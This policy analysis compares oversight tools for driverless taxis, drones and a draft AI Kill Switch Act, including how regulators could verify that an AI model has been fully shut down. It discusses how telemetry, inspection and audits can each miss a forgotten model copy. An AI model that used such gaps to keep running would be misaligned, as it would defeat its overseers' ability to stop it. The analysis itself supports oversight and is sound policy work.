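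Independent audits could fill part of this gap, but California does not require them for remote assistance. Waymo told Markey that its 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD also covered cybersecurity and checked that its staff were giving advice rather than driving. That check is useful because California requires permits for remote drivers but not for assistants. However, Waymo had the audit done voluntarily, and the testing rules do not require another after the blackout. A regulator could require a new audit after any serious failure and let the auditor choose which recorded sessions to review.

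### Drone records and inspections

European drone rules give inspectors more power. An operator in the specific category must keep its maintenance records and information about its flights, including unusual events, for three years. Even if there has been no accident, it must give the aviation authority access to its premises, aircraft, documents and data, including when a contractor does the work.

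The US rules for small drones are lighter. Part 107 does not require a general flight log, though a waiver can add one as a condition. The FAA can inspect or test a drone on request. The pilot must report an accident within 10 days if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. A pilot would not normally have to report a drone that loses its link over a town and lands safely in a park, although the FAA could learn a lot from 20 such landings.

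The proposed Part 108 would require operators to keep records of flights, maintenance and staff training. Regulators should then be able to check an operator's account against these records. For remote intervention, the most useful entries would show when the link failed, when a person noticed, and what the drone did in between.

The lack of a flight recorder limited what investigators could learn from the Goodwood crash, so a regulator needs to decide before a drone flies what it must record.

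### Checking whether an AI model has stopped

The U.S. Congress's draft AI Kill Switch Act contains a check that the vehicle rules lack. Once a company confirms that it has carried out a shutdown order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must verify this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Any one of these methods would satisfy the clause, but each would detect different mistakes.

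Telemetry means automatic readings, such as the number of requests each server is handling. It could show within minutes that 700 known servers had stopped handling requests, but it would not reveal a server missing from the company's list. An inspector might find that server if it was in the building being inspected. An audit could compare the list with bills from cloud providers and records of who had copied the model weights. An audit would take longer but would have the best chance of finding a copy that everyone had forgotten.

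In July 2026, OpenAI's staff overlooked a model version and mistakenly reported that all work had stopped. Readings from the versions they knew about would have supported that report, so the Secretary would do best to start with telemetry and follow it with an audit, even though the draft allows a choice.

The draft does not require companies to hold regular shutdown drills before they receive an order, so a company's first complete shutdown could come during an emergency. The Secretary could reduce this risk by using the draft's investigation powers, which include subpoenas for documents and testimony, to ask for the results of any drill the company had run. The Secretary might also be able to require drills by rule, by arguing that a company cannot "maintain" an ability it never tests. A company could reply that Congress would have mentioned drills if it had wanted them.

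The provision that excuses technical defects corrected within 30 days gives companies less reason to avoid looking for faults, because a company that finds one during a drill can fix it without penalty. But the 30 days start when the company discovers the fault. A company that never runs drills may not discover a fault until a real failure, and can still claim the excuse then. Compulsory drills would remove this advantage of skipping them.

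Outsiders would see little of this process, because the draft exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Secrecy about where copies of a model run is reasonable, because that information would help a thief. Secrecy about how long a shutdown took or how many copies staff missed is harder to justify.

The British "last-resort" clause requires regular exercises, but their value would depend on the regulations made under the clause. An annual tabletop discussion might satisfy it without revealing that a shutdown command fails to reach a customer's private network.

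### How Cruise lost its permits

The most important test of sanctions so far involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The next night, about ten Cruise taxis stopped in North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed poor mobile connections caused by the crowd at a music festival.

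On 17 August, a Cruise taxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless taxis by day and 150 at night. The cut was voluntary because the rules at the time let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit but not formally restrict it.

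An accident on 2 October ended the service. A Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling over. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet and left her with severe injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the accident. The DMV said the video ended when the taxi first stopped. It said it learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video at the meeting.

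Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video in their meetings with regulators. Internet problems may have prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it aloud, because they intended the video to show it. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators, but it criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude towards regulators.

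On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The commission suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day. Cruise could still test with a driver on board in California. Two days later, it halted its driverless operations across the United States.

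The chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

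The voluntary cut had halved the number of taxis on the street, but each remaining taxi still had the fault that caused the dragging. The smaller fleet reduced the chance of such an accident on any given night but not its severity.

Officials watched a video that Cruise controlled, over a connection that may have failed, and relied on Cruise to point out the worst part. A duty to hand over the complete recording within a day would have prevented much of the dispute over what they saw. California's current rules let the DMV demand footage after a crash, but they require companies to store sensor data only from the period before a collision, and the dragging happened afterwards. The state should extend that period until the vehicle has made its final stop and someone has checked the scene.

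Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a harsher deterrent by making it a criminal offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold it in certain circumstances.

### Restrictions short of suspension

The California DMV can now order restrictions that it previously had to request from Cruise. Its new powers include limiting a manufacturer's fleet size, operating area and hours, and requiring a driver or support staff in the vehicle under certain conditions. These restrictions suit remote intervention well because a regulator can match them to the part of the system that failed.

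| Problem | Restriction that would fit |
|---|---|
| Too few remote assistants for a sudden surge | A smaller fleet, overall or in one district |
| A link that fails on particular streets | Removal of those streets from the approved area |
| Too few staff at night | Shorter operating hours |
| Remote staff who cannot move a stopped vehicle | A person on board |

The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it has evidence of an imminent hazard, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury. A taxi that drags pedestrians clearly meets this definition. A fleet that blocks streets during a power cut is a harder case, because the injury would be an indirect result of delaying an ambulance. The DMV must give 15 days' notice of an ordinary suspension or revocation, and the manufacturer has 60 days to demand a hearing.

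Milder sanctions should make the DMV more willing to act. Suspending a large taxi service strands its passengers and invites a legal fight, so officials may hesitate until someone is badly hurt, but they can cap a fleet after the first evening of problems. However, they might choose a cap because it is easier, even when every vehicle has the same dangerous fault and the service should be suspended.

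The conditions for lifting a sanction are too weak. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data on how it has fixed the problem and satisfy the DMV. Under the rules for suspensions, the manufacturer must stop testing only until it "has described" how it has dealt with the deficiencies. A company that lost its permit because its staff could not handle a surge of requests should have to handle a simulated surge before it gets the permit back.

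A suspended taxi company must also regain its authority to carry passengers. The commission has asked whether its staff should be able to restore that authority once the DMV has reinstated the company's permit. Waymo supports the idea and wants the commissioners involved only in unusual cases. Letting staff decide would avoid a second long delay, but it would also make the DMV's weak condition for reinstatement more important.

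### Fines compared with lost permission

Cruise's three payments to public authorities totaled about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of what General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, because it stopped the driverless service in the company's home city and probably helped persuade General Motors that the business was not worth further investment.

For a smaller example of the difference, suppose a driverless taxi company sells 100,000 rides a week in one city at $20 each. Keeping ten more remote assistants on duty at all hours would require 42 extra employees at $50,000 each a year. Without them, a power cut once every four years would leave 60 taxis blocking emergency crews for longer than California's 2026 law, SB 1246, allows.

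| Item | Cost each time | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum SB 1246 penalty of $10,000 for each of 60 taxis | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Lost fares from halving the fleet for a month | $4.3 million | $1.1 million |
| Lost fares from suspending the service for a month | $8.7 million | $2.2 million |
| Hiring the extra assistants | – | $2.1 million |

On these assumptions, a company that considered only the fines would not hire the assistants. A month's suspension would just make hiring worthwhile, but only if the company was certain of being suspended. If it put the chance at one in four, the expected cost would fall to about $540,000 a year. A fleet cut that the regulator reliably imposes could therefore deter the company more than a suspension it rarely uses. Either penalty could also lead the company to choose a cheaper solution, such as taking taxis off the road as soon as the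 queue starts to grow.

Another advantage of suspending a company's permission to operate, rather than imposing a single fine, is that the suspension can last until the company solves the problem. Every week of delay then costs the company more money, whereas a fine costs the same whether it hires staff the next day or never does.

AI developers in the United States hold no comparable permission that a regulator could withdraw. The draft AI Kill Switch Act relies on daily fines and lawsuits by the Attorney General. The Secretary could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider the company's good faith, its previous violations and whether it had disclosed the violation voluntarily. Giving credit for disclosure is sensible, since Cruise's case shows how much a regulator depends on the company's account. But a developer whose shutdown function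 failed could keep selling access to its other models during the hearing. A more useful sanction would bar the developer from releasing a new model until it had shut down an existing one in front of an inspector.
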